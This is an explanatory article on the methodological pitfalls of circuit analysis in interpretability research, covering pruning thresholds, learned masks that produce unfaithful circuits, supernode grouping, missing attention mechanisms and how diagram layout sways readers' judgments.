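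The attention heads seemed to show the opposite, but most of the overlap came from how the software broke ties. When Sheng and Fu took the ten heads with the most connections in each graph, the index was 0.666, or about eight heads in common. The scores were simple counts, and many heads had the same count. The software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, which is the same for both checkpoints, so it tended to pick the same heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, leaving the graphs and scores unchanged, the index fell to 0.028, or less than one head in common on average. In a separate analysis with no ties at the cut-off, the overlap was 0.006, about what chance would produce.

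Influence scores in attribution graphs are decimals that will rarely tie, so this error is unlikely there. A random baseline is still needed more generally. When Sheng and Fu extracted a graph twice from the same checkpoint, the groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly more than the 0.75 to 0.77 for random selections of the same size at 75% sparsity.

The ranking of models by circuit size was more stable. Sheng and Fu compared models that had started a final round of reinforcement learning from three different checkpoints. Within each kind of graph, the ranking stayed the same when the researchers repeated the extraction or represented attention differently. But for the fixed-loss graph, it changed when they raised the limit on prediction error from 0.04 to 0.08, so even a claim about which model has the larger circuit can depend on the threshold.

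They also tested one structural claim by intervention. Some components appeared in the core circuits for combined proofs but not in those for the simple rules involved. Removing these components from the sparse model reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simple proofs stayed at 99.5% or above.

In response to these problems, Sheng and Fu propose that every circuit study state:

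- which graph it reports, with the extraction rule and the pruning threshold;
- how it scores components and breaks ties;
- what overlap a random baseline would give;
- whether it represents the two inputs to an attention pattern, called queries and keys, as one node or two;
- the level at which it compares circuits, such as heads or connections;
- any control tests that limit what the result means.

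Much of this would fit in the caption of a published attribution graph. The caption for the default security-group graph could include "node threshold 0.8, 55 nodes, completeness 0.70" and a link to the 137-node version, so readers can see which paths pruning removed.

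## When pruning for task performance yields a clean but wrong circuit

*Learned-mask pruning* searches for a small set of nodes that can still perform a chosen task when everything else in the model is ablated, whereas the thresholds described so far all cut off a ranking. The resulting circuits are often tiny and easy to read, but several studies from 2026 show that these circuits can perform the task in a way the full model doesn't.

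### How a learned mask works

The software gives every node an adjustable number. If the number is above zero, the node works normally. Otherwise the software ablates the node by fixing its activity, either at its average over the training data (*mean ablation*) or at zero (*zero ablation*). The pattern of kept and ablated nodes is the *mask*, and an optimiser adjusts it to make this sum as small as possible:

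task loss + λ × number of nodes kept

The task loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the pruned model assigns to the correct answer. A loss of 0.15 means p is typically about 86%, and a loss of 0.05 means about 95%. The constant λ is the penalty for each node kept. Each node is either on or off, so a tiny adjustment to the number that controls it usually changes nothing, which would leave the optimiser with no direction to follow. The software therefore treats the on-off switch as a smooth curve when it calculates how to adjust each number.

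Learned pruning repeatedly runs the retained nodes alone and changes the selection until they produce the right answer. Influence pruning never tests the retained nodes on their own.

### The case for small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI combined learned pruning with an unusual training method. They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, so a circuit diagram needs few arrows.

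They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and pruned the models to a loss of 0.15 on each task. The sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of ordinary, or *dense*, models that predicted code about equally well.

In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The published diagram shows all 12 nodes and 9 edges of the circuit. One neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

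Gao and colleagues checked that the circuits could do the tasks with everything else mean-ablated, and that removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged performance. The circuit for counting nested brackets averages over the preceding text, so they also predicted that the model would fail on very long lists, and the unpruned model did. This result is stronger evidence than the circuit's size, because it comes from testing the whole model on inputs that weren't used in pruning.

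Gao and colleagues concede in an appendix that their circuits aren't fully faithful, meaning that they don't completely match the model's own computation. The circuits don't fully pass *causal scrubbing*, a stricter test that replaces the activity of supposedly irrelevant nodes with values they take on other inputs. But Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because pushing a network into an unusual state should hurt its performance much more often than help it. This is reasonable for an ablation chosen in advance, but an optimiser can search for the rare ablations that help.

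### A replication with a nonsense task

In the LessWrong forum post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of the three tasks, and two of them did on the third. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then compared them with the models they came from.

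In the simplest task, the model reads a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods" and must continue with "she" or "he" to match the name. A circuit of about 10 nodes was enough for this task. Drori then changed the correct answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. The model had no reason to learn this rule, since "when leo went to the woods, is" isn't grammatical. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05.

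The nonsense task needed three times as many nodes, which is somewhat reassuring. The task was also easy in one respect, because the circuit only had to sort the prompts' ten names into two groups. But real tasks vary in difficulty, so a researcher with a single 30-node circuit couldn't tell from its size whether it describes something the model does.

#### A missing step and changed roles

Even for the real pronoun task, one pruned circuit left out an important step. In the original model, an attention head attends from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit had none of the nodes that direct this attention, so the head averaged over all the words. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes were strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so the average contained little except the name. A diagram of this circuit would correctly show information moving from the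 name to the pronoun, but would omit how the original model directs attention to the name.

Some nodes also changed their roles. Drori gives three examples:

- a node that was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original;
- a node that tracked the gender of the first name at the end of the sentence, although its activity there didn't depend on that name in the original;
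- a node that separated questions from statements, although its activity at the end of a sentence didn't distinguish them in the original.

If a researcher labeled these boxes based on the pruned model's behavior, the labels would be wrong for the original model, and nothing in the diagram would show the error.

#### One hundred pruning runs

The clearest failure came from sentences with two people, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In every prompt used for pruning, the two names had opposite genders, so two rules gave the same answers: use the first name's gender, or use the opposite of the second name's gender. The second rule is always wrong when both names have the same gender.

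The full model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they matched, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori pruned the model 100 times, changing only the random starting mask and the order of the data, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the correct pronoun when the genders matched. They passed the test used for pruning but would have led a researcher to infer the wrong rule.

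The problem comes partly from the choice of prompts, since more varied ones would have separated the two rules. The second rule may also play a minor part in the full model, which would fit the drop from 89% to 81%. In that case, pruning made a weak mechanism look like the whole explanation. Either way, a researcher who ran the software once could easily have published a readable circuit that mispredicts the model's behavior, and another run with the same settings might have produced a different circuit.

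### How the wrong nodes can give the right answer

In a comment on the post, a researcher who works on a related method suggested that if a mask can ablate many nodes at once, pruning can remove important nodes whose effects happen to cancel out.

For example, suppose six nodes contribute +5, +3, +1, −1, −3 and −4 to the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. The total is +1, which gives the right answer a probability of 73%. If the mask keeps only the +5 and −4 nodes, the total is still +1, so the two-node circuit seems to reproduce the model perfectly. But the ablated nodes do matter. If we restore just the −1 and −3 nodes, the total becomes −3 and the probability falls to 5%.

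The same freedom may explain the nonsense task. A mask that keeps only the −4 node makes the model score the other answer higher. In a large network with many positive and negative contributions, an optimiser can probably find a subset that follows almost any simple rule.

Drori proposed a second explanation, based on *layer normalisation*, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard size. If pruning removes most of the activity, normalisation amplifies what is left. Suppose the final activity has a component of 2 that favours the right answer and 20 units of other activity at right angles to it. The total length is √(2² + 20²) ≈ 20.1, so dividing by it gives a useful component of about 0.10. A circuit that keeps only a quarter of the useful component, 0.5, and 1 unit of the rest has a length of about 1.12. Its useful component after normalisation is about 0.45, more than four times the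 normalised value before pruning.

To prevent this, Drori froze the normalisation at the full model's scale, which would reduce the component in the example to 0.025. The circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger, as expected from this explanation. But freezing improved performance on same-gender prompts in one model and worsened it in a smaller one, so rescaling isn't the whole problem, although Drori notes that the results may depend on the pruning settings chosen for each model.

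#### The same problems in image classifiers

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found similar problems in vision transformers. Zhang trained masks to make the model assign images of one class to an unrelated class. The resulting circuits did this for 92.9% of new images, using 19% of the model's 74,160 nodes. They were much larger than Drori's circuits, but Drori had mostly used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits, and suspected that mean ablation might be more faithful. Zhang used mean ablation and still found nonsense circuits, so mean ablation alone doesn't prevent them.

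Freezing the normalisation also reduced the accuracy of ordinary class circuits by 22.6 percentage points in the dense model. To limit such shortcuts, Zhang made three changes:

- the masks had to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct labels;
- normalisation could no longer amplify the remaining activity;
- comparisons between models used circuits that matched their models equally well.

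With these changes, vision transformers from which Zhang had removed 70% or 90% of the weights had slightly larger circuits than the original, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points of all nodes. Sparse weights therefore don't guarantee small circuits, though this doesn't refute Gao and colleagues, who trained sparse language models from the start instead of removing weights from a finished image classifier.

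The improved method also found circuits that the model depends on. Zhang removed 70% of the weights without retraining, then restored some of those inside the original circuit for each class. This undid 94% of the damage to the classes when the weights to remove were chosen one way and 81% when they were chosen another way. Restoring the same number of similar weights outside the circuit undid only 8% and 6%. Learned masks can therefore find parts that a model depends on, if the optimiser has fewer ways to score well with the wrong circuit.

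### Pruning against an adversary

A more direct defence against cancellation is to restore the ablated parts in the most damaging combination. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) built this into their pruning in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They first split the weight matrices of a small, 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces called *subcomponents*, then looked for the ones that mattered at each token for a given prediction.

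They pruned each graph in two ways. Ordinary pruning ablated everything outside the mask, as in the methods above. Adversarial pruning added a second search, which fully or partly restored ablated subcomponents to harm the prediction as much as possible. The mask had to keep enough subcomponents to withstand this.

| Prediction | Probability in the full model | Subcomponents after ordinary pruning | Subcomponents after adversarial pruning |
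|---|---|---|---|
| "her" in "The princess lost her crown." | 0.586 | 6 | 150 |
| "his" in "The prince lost his crown." | 0.512 | 6 | 160 |
| A closing angle bracket after a pair of letters | 0.547 | 14 | 158 |

For the princess, the graph with six subcomponents raised the probability of "her" to 0.895, well above the full model's 0.586. When the adversary restored some of the ablated parts, that probability fell below 0.0005. The larger graph gave "her" a probability of 1.000 by itself and 0.443 against the adversary, so it was much more robust but still incomplete.

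The six-node example suggests why the larger graph was even more confident than the smaller one. The smallest set that always gives the right answer is the three positive nodes. Alone they add up to +9, and if the adversary restores every negative node, the total is still +1, the same as in the full model. Nodes that oppose the right answer aren't needed to reach it, so the mask can drop them. An adversarially pruned graph may therefore also leave out opposing effects, which a reader needs to understand why the model isn't more confident.

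The comparison somewhat favours the larger graphs, because Bushnaq and colleagues optimised them against the same kind of adversary used in the test. The bracket example is a more independent check. When they removed the outputs of one attention layer from the full model at the relevant position, the probability of the closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015, so this layer clearly matters. When they removed the same outputs from the larger graph, with everything outside it ablated, the probability stayed at about 1.000, so this ordinary test would have made an essential step look unnecessary. Under the adversarial test, the same removal lowered the probability to 0.021.

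The small graphs do show real parts of the model's computation. The six subcomponents for the princess form two paths, one carrying the idea of a female person forward from "princess" and the other using the verb "lost" to promote a pronoun. These subcomponents are almost exactly the strongest parts of the two main paths in the larger graph, and they also produced "her" when the sentence began with "The lady". But the small graph omits much of what else has to happen for the model to predict "her", including the suppression of paths that lead to other words.

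Pruning can undermine conclusions that go beyond the main paths. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess sentence with only the six subcomponents from the prince graph, the model predicted "his". They take this as evidence that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it, but it is weak evidence about the full model because the test removed nearly everything that could have contradicted it.

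Nobody knows how strong the adversary should be. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a weak adversary misses important parts, while a very strong one can make a good explanation fail by combining random noise from unused parts of the network. They suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations researchers are likely to perform.

### What size and readability can show

A learned circuit's small size is weak evidence that the circuit is correct, because the optimiser was set up to make it small. The optimiser also has an enormous number of circuits to choose from, since even a network with only 1,000 nodes has about 2 × 10⁵⁷ subsets of 30. Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task to find good settings, and report that learned pruning found far smaller circuits than ranking nodes by attribution. Circuit size alone can't show whether learned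 pruning is better at discarding irrelevant nodes or at finding shortcuts.

Good performance is ambiguous for the same reason. In one of Zhang's heavily pruned image models, circuits trained on the correct labels separated their class from others with 90.4% accuracy, while the model itself was 82.6% accurate. The princess graph also outperformed its model. A circuit that outperforms the whole model must omit something that affects the model's answers, so a very high score should make researchers suspicious.

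A circuit's readability may also come from the pruning. Once pruning has silenced most of a node's inputs, the node can respond to a single concept that it doesn't represent in the full model, as with Drori's question detector. Researchers also tend to study the circuits that look easiest to explain. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks to study in detail because their circuits seemed simple, and they write that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability".

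A better check is to compare each node's activity before and after pruning, or to test the circuit's predictions on prompts that the pruning never used. Measuring whether a circuit contains the most important nodes is hard. Drori ablated nodes one at a time and found the circuits missed many of the 20 nodes with the largest effects. But many of the missing nodes had no recognisable meaning and may only have kept the network's activity in its normal range, so Drori wasn't convinced this was a fair test.

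Drori stresses that the results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and provide little evidence against training sparse models. Researchers can study these models without pruning them for a task. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) uses an automated method to test whether people can understand individual weights across all the training data, which avoids explanations that hold only for a narrow set of prompts.

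Drori also expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than these circuits, because their pruning doesn't directly optimise task performance, but adds that someone should check. This is plausible for the pruning step, but optimisation also shapes an attribution graph earlier, when researchers train the transcoder. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) finds, in a toy model whose true circuit is known, that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gives the same results. The Copenhagen features that the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into the first layer may be an example in a real language model. If the transcoder has already removed the intermediate steps, changing the pruning threshold can't restore them.

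## What is merged into boxes and what is left out

A published schematic rarely shows each surviving node individually. Researchers merge some of the nodes into labeled boxes called supernodes and leave out most of the rest. In 15 hand-annotated graphs, Patel and colleagues counted an average of 33.7 features in 6.6 boxes per graph. A graph of this kind has about 585 features at a pruning threshold of 0.7, so roughly 94% of the features that survive pruning are not in any box.

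### How researchers build supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the logits, or have similar incoming and outgoing edges. They choose among these criteria based on the claim they want the figure to illustrate. They also generally want the features in a box to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction.

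The three "digital" features in the acronym graph are an easy case, but other boxes are more mixed. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one box contains features for the name "Michael", a feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and features with several unrelated meanings. One of these responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". Including it is defensible, because it responds to the name and the prompt doesn't mention synergy, but the box's label doesn't indicate its other meaning.

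Researchers group features into supernodes partly because features are often narrower than the concepts people want to discuss. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A box labelled "say during" would therefore contain different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether two diagrams show the same mechanism.

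Ameisen and colleagues also tried to automate the grouping by clustering features according to their output directions or their edges in the graph, but no method could produce the range of groupings they needed for their claims. This is unsurprising, since a method based on one kind of similarity can't reproduce boxes that people built on another. Grouping by hand is more flexible, but that also makes it easy to draw boxes that suit a hypothesis. They call the process somewhat subjective, and they left readers to judge whether the groups make sense rather than measuring this themselves.

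### How pooling makes a box prominent

To calculate the arrow from a source box S to a target box T, Ameisen and colleagues use this formula:

edge(S→T) = Σₜ [e(t) × Σₛ normalised weight(s→t)] / Σₜ e(t)

Here s runs over the features in S, t runs over the features in T, and e(t) is the share of t's input that comes from outside T. The formula sums over the source features but averages over the target features, so a box with many features can have strong outgoing arrows even if each feature contributes little.

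For example, suppose an output gets 12% of its input from one strong feature and 4% from each of six weak ones. If a researcher puts the six weak features in one box, its arrow has a weight of 24%, twice that of the strong feature, although each feature in the box is a third as strong. This total is fair if the six features work together. It misleads readers who take the box for a single component or compare it with a box that contains only one feature, such as the "say _A" box in the acronym graph.

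Pruning can also remove a concept before its features are pooled. Suppose a concept has 30 features with an influence score of 0.01 each, and pruning removes every node below 0.02. The whole concept disappears, while a concept with the same total influence in a single feature of 0.3 survives. The number of features a transcoder learns for a concept can therefore make its box stronger or eliminate it. Ameisen and colleagues found that "during" features became narrower as the transcoder grew, so a concept may look different in a diagram only because the transcoder is larger.

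### When a label is wrong

A wrong feature name can change the apparent algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues first labeled one addition feature a detector of sums ending in 5, based on the text that followed in examples where it was active. They later renamed it "_6 + _9", after the final digits of the two numbers it detects. Both labels fit the prompt they were studying, 36 + 59, but only a detector of sums ending in 5 would also respond to 32 + 63.

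Under the first label, the feature would already contain the last digit of the answer. Under the correct one, it is an entry in a lookup table, and a later feature combines such entries into "sum ends in 5". The model needs this intermediate step because a single feature can't detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Its input is one amount for the first number plus another for the second, so

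input(1+4) + input(2+3) = input(1+3) + input(2+4)

because both sides contain the same four amounts. If the feature is active for 1+4 and 2+3, both inputs on the left exceed its threshold, so at least one on the right must exceed it too. The feature would then also respond to 1+3 or 2+4, which don't add up to 5.

Arithmetic is unusual because researchers can test every input. They can't do this for a feature that seems to detect harmful requests, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that broad labels such as "harmful request" and "unknown entity" cover features with quite different roles. Even the corrected addition label may describe the transcoder better than the model. In their 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues note evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs show lookup tables instead, possibly because transcoder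 training doesn't preserve such geometric structures.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much labels explain in *ADAG*, a system for grouping and describing features automatically. An expert described eight boxes from a circuit for state capitals. A language model then used the descriptions to predict which words activate each box and which logits the box raises or lowers. On average, the predictions correlated with the true values at 0.78 for the words and 0.65 for the logits. For the box labelled "state", the figures were 0.93 and 0.48. A good description of what activates a box can therefore be a poor guide to the box's effects, which readers need to know to understand its outgoing arrows.

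### Automatic grouping

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* groups features by how they behave across several texts. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a language model suggests concepts such as Dallas, Texas and capital, and a person checks the list. The software then runs short prompts about each concept, such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and records where each feature is most active. Fixed rules assign each feature a role and a name, and features with the same role and name share a box.

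This makes grouping repeatable and makes it easier to spot a feature that responds to "Dallas" in one sentence but to unrelated words elsewhere. But the names depend on the chosen probes. When the probes were in English, the method found no valid groups for a French prompt about opposites. The method also names a feature "Say (Austin)" if the feature is most active just before "Austin", without checking that the feature promotes that word.

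ADAG compares features by the input words that activate them and by their effects on the output. Arora and colleagues point out that nobody had defined what makes a good supernode, because earlier grouping was manual. They propose that the features in a supernode should play similar roles, that no supernode should be much larger than the others, and that a supernode shouldn't combine features with opposite effects on the output. To enforce the last rule, they set negative similarities to zero and take the harmonic mean of the input and output similarities. Two features with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 score 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5.

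When a standard clustering method divided the neurons in the capitals circuits into 16 groups, 14.4% of the pairs within its groups had opposite effects on every output. The paper's own method reduced this to 0.1%. Opposing features in one box can cancel each other, so the box may seem unimportant when someone alters it as a whole.

Patel and colleagues have a language model group features based on written descriptions of them. The model's boxes scored at least about as well as human ones on automatic tests of interpretability, but these tests are a poor measure of how many features are merged into each box. With the 50 most influential features, the model made an average of 7.1 boxes with about 4 features each. With all the features, it made 8.3 boxes with about 26 each, and the scores didn't fall. Two diagrams with almost the same number of boxes could therefore differ more than sixfold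 in features per box.

The method also does not use each feature's layer, position or connections. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure, so they probably would not have distinguished a lookup table from a sum.

### What the schematic leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their schematics account for. The schematics often omit parts that are "boring" but necessary, such as features that indicate an addition prompt is a maths problem. A low score would therefore partly reflect the decision to simplify the figure, and the mechanism shown could still be correct.

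This is reasonable for an illustration, but readers can't tell whether a schematic covers most of the computation or a small fraction of it. What counts as boring depends on the question. For someone who wants to know why the model answers with a number at all, the maths-problem features may be the most interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing related prompts and leaving out features that are active on all of them, which would at least give readers a stated rule for what was left out.

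Two scores could show how much is missing. The completeness score, described earlier, measures how much of each node's input comes from retained, non-error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the *replacement score* as the share of influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that passes only through non-error nodes. In the backward random walk, this is the chance that a walk from the output reaches a token rather than ending at an error node. For a pruned graph, both scores count the removed nodes as errors.

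If the path from a token to the output has three steps, and each node on it gets 90% of its input from the previous one and 10% from errors, the completeness score is 0.9. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, because the errors at each step reduce the share of the output that traces back to the token.

The probe-prompting project calculated both scores on five prompts, first for its pruned graphs and then for only the features it had put in boxes. The average completeness score fell from 0.90 to 0.83, and the average replacement score fell from 0.70 to 0.54, so even this careful selection lost almost a quarter of the unbroken paths, weighted by influence. The scores measure only how much the selected features cover, and they stay nearly the same if someone divides those features into meaningless boxes.

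### How cross-layer transcoders shorten the chain

A step can also be missing because the transcoder has no separate feature for it. Ameisen and colleagues measured the average number of steps from a token to the output, giving stronger paths more weight. The average was 2.3 for cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 for per-layer ones. They illustrate the difference with the Copenhagen prompt described earlier.

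The exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features is missing from the cross-layer graph because an early Copenhagen feature can write directly to many later layers. The graph shows that feature producing effects that several later features may produce in the original model.

Some repetition is probably not worth drawing. In many models, total activity grows from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying a piece of information or it will be drowned out. Merging these repeated steps makes the graph easier to read and makes it less likely that one missing feature will break the chain. But if the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark helps the model reach its answer, the shorter graph omits part of the mechanism.

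A graph with shorter paths can get a higher replacement score even if it is less faithful. For a prompt completed with "telephone", the cross-layer and per-layer graphs had similar completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Much of this gap may come from path length. If about 80% of the input remains after each step in the cross-layer graph, 60% is left after 2.3 steps, while 78% per step in the per-layer graph leaves 40% after 3.7 steps. The calculation is rough because the path lengths don't come from the telephone prompt, but the results are close to the measured scores.

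Having more active features can also raise the replacement score. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, the transcoder that reproduced the MLP outputs least accurately still had the second-highest score of four designs. The paper attributes this to the transcoder's 452 active features per token, compared with a budget of 360 for the highest-scoring design.

### Error nodes and suppressed features

Sometimes error nodes make up most of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request. A schematic showing only the remaining features would make the refusal seem to start at the reply, although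 the model must have used information from the request. Lindsey and colleagues also report in their review that error nodes often prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits.

Suppressed features are harder to notice, because by default the graph contains only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which features for familiar names can switch off. Suppose a "can't answer" feature gets +5 from other sources and −6 from a feature for Michael Jordan. Its total is −1, so it is inactive, and the graph omits both its node and the arrow with a weight of −6. The graph therefore doesn't show that the Michael Jordan feature stopped the model from declining to answer, and the features that promote "basketball" seem to explain the answer by themselves.

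Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect it matters. To find candidates, Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented Michael Batkin, and focused on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works well when there is an obvious prompt to compare against. They also suggest looking for features that would become active if someone ablated a single other feature, but a transcoder can have tens of millions of inactive features to search.

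### Missing attention patterns

The standard graphs show what information attention moved between tokens, but not why the model attended to those tokens. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has strong arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which suggests only that the model repeated a name. It leaves out the important fact that the model attends to "Sally" because that word followed "Aunt" earlier.

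In another example, the model has to choose the year in which the Second World War ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865. The graph attributes the answer "B" mainly to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this gap makes their graphs essentially useless.

Kamath and colleagues fill part of the gap by breaking down the attention score, which determines how strongly one position attends to another. The score depends on a query from the position that receives information and a key from the position that supplies it. Apart from bias and error terms, it is a sum over pairs of features:

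attention score = Σᵢⱼ (query feature i × key feature j × interaction weight ij)

A query feature with activation 2, a key feature with activation 3 and an interaction weight of 0.5 would add 3 to the score. Kamath and colleagues list the strongest pairs and record how much each attention head contributes to each arrow.

In the Sally example, some heads carry the information that the previous word was "Aunt" to the first "Sally". Other heads then attend to that position from the final "Aunt", partly because "Sally" is a name and partly because it is an aunt's name. In the multiple-choice example, the relevant heads attend to features that mark a correct answer. Error nodes hide much of how the model computes those features, so the extended graph still doesn't show how the model knows the date.

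Two answers can differ entirely because of which attention heads carry the signal. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, features on the word "banana" send strong signals to later features that judge the statement, and the source features don't explain why the judgements differ. One set of heads attends to "banana" and carries the signal when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. An ordinary graph would attribute this comparison to the banana features, although the attention heads make it.

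Attention is hard to add to diagrams built with transcoders because an arrow can span many layers, and the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers crossed. With ten heads per layer, a signal that crosses five layers can take more than 160,000 routes, even without counting token positions. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using a different kind of auxiliary network that places features at every layer, but arrows through MLP layers are then no longer exact. They also have no automatic way to find the important negative effects that stop a head from attending to other words.

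OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, instead gives attention its own nodes. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes an early version that replaced both the attention and the MLP layers of a two-layer model with sparse units. The graph showed the same kind of copying as in the Sally example, but the model was too limited to show much else.

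The team has since scaled up the approach of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* in what it calls *complete replacement models*. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia users can now make these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Triangles stand for attention features and circles for transcoder features. Selecting a triangle also shows the individual features and query–key pairs that contribute most to its attention, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. "Complete" means that the method covers both attention and MLP layers, not that the graph explains everything the model does.

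Recent work such as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* still uses the standard kind of graph, so readers need to check which kind they are looking at.

Another option is to make the attention simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that removes most of a model's attention connections. The retrained model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs than the ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attention effects behind an average arrow. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the effect, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. These graphs are much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model. The original GPT-2 may spread the same work over many more heads for reasons the simpler graph can't show.

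## How node placement affects judgments of importance

In the interactive version of an attribution graph, the software places each node by token and layer. Each column stands for a token and each row for a layer, with the prompt along the bottom and the likely next tokens at the top. A feature that takes its input at layer 5 on the word "Digital" always sits in that layer's row and that word's column, regardless of how strong its influence is.

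These positions show where a feature is active but not how important it is. In the five-node example used earlier, U would be below X and Y because it feeds them, even though it has the highest influence score. The features that directly promote the answer are mostly in the last column, at the right-hand edge, while the middle of the diagram contains features active on words halfway through the prompt.

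The grid can also place related nodes far apart. In the acronym graph, the "Digital" features sit above the word "Digital" and the "say D_" features sit above the last token, several columns away, even though strong arrows connect them. Cross-layer transcoders also make the rows harder to read, because a feature appears only in the row where it takes its input. The Copenhagen features described earlier would therefore all sit near the bottom, although their effects reach much higher rows.

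Authors choose where to put the boxes in a schematic, so Ameisen and colleagues warn readers of their intervention figures not to assume that a box's position matches a token's. Their schematic for 36 + 59 has three parallel paths from the numbers to the answer, with the path for the sum's rough size on the left, the moderate-precision path in the middle, and the path for the final digit on the right. This order is sensible, but it puts the moderate-precision path in the center for reasons unrelated to its strength. Whether this affects judgments of importance depends on how readers interpret position.

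### One network in several arrangements

The best-known experiments used diagrams of social networks, in which nodes stand for people and edges for contact between them. In *The Effect of Spatial Arrangement on Judgments and Errors in Interpreting Graphs*, McGrath, Blythe and Krackhardt (1997) drew one network in five arrangements and showed three of them to each of 80 graduate students. The students' judgments of who was prominent, who bridged groups and who belonged together changed with the arrangement, although the connections stayed the same. McGrath and Blythe (2004) later summarised the result in *Do You See What I Want You to See?*, reporting that people drawn near the centre seemed more prominent than people at the edge.

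According to *Effects of Sociogram Drawing Conventions and Edge Crossings in Social Network Visualization* (Huang, Hong and Eades, 2007), a node's position mattered most when the node was structurally unimportant. If this also holds for circuit diagrams, a bad layout is more likely to mislead readers about minor nodes than about major ones. Later authors sometimes also cite a 1995 conference paper for these findings, but the Information Sciences Institute's *Papers on social network visualization* lists the 1997 article as a longer version of that paper, so the two aren't independent evidence.

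A related experiment gives more detail about grouping. McGrath, Blythe and Krackhardt (1996), in *Seeing Groups in Graph Layouts*, used a network of 26 bank employees with 93 connections, in which fieldwork at the bank suggested two groups. They drew it in three ways:

- with two separate clusters and only two edges between them;
- with the same two clusters, except that one person sat in the wrong one;
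- with three clusters and many edges between them.

The participants were 61 graduate students, who sorted the people into up to five groups by clicking on them.

| Layout | Students who found two groups | Average time | Effect of a direct connection on grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | 45% | 73 s | +26 points |
| Two clusters, one person misplaced | 38% | about 100 s | +23 points |
| Three clusters | 9% | 133 s | +4 points |

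The last column shows how much more likely students were to put two people in the same group when an edge joined them directly, compared with unconnected pairs the same distance apart on the page. An edge made a large difference in the first layout but almost none in the third, where students grouped people mainly by how close together they were. About half of the students found three groups in the third layout, matching the three clusters on the page.

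Misplacing one person also affected how students saw others. In the first layout, four people stood out as links between the two groups. After the researchers moved someone else into the wrong cluster, students placed those four firmly inside their own groups, and their answers no longer showed them as links. Moving one box in a schematic could therefore change how readers understand boxes that haven't moved.

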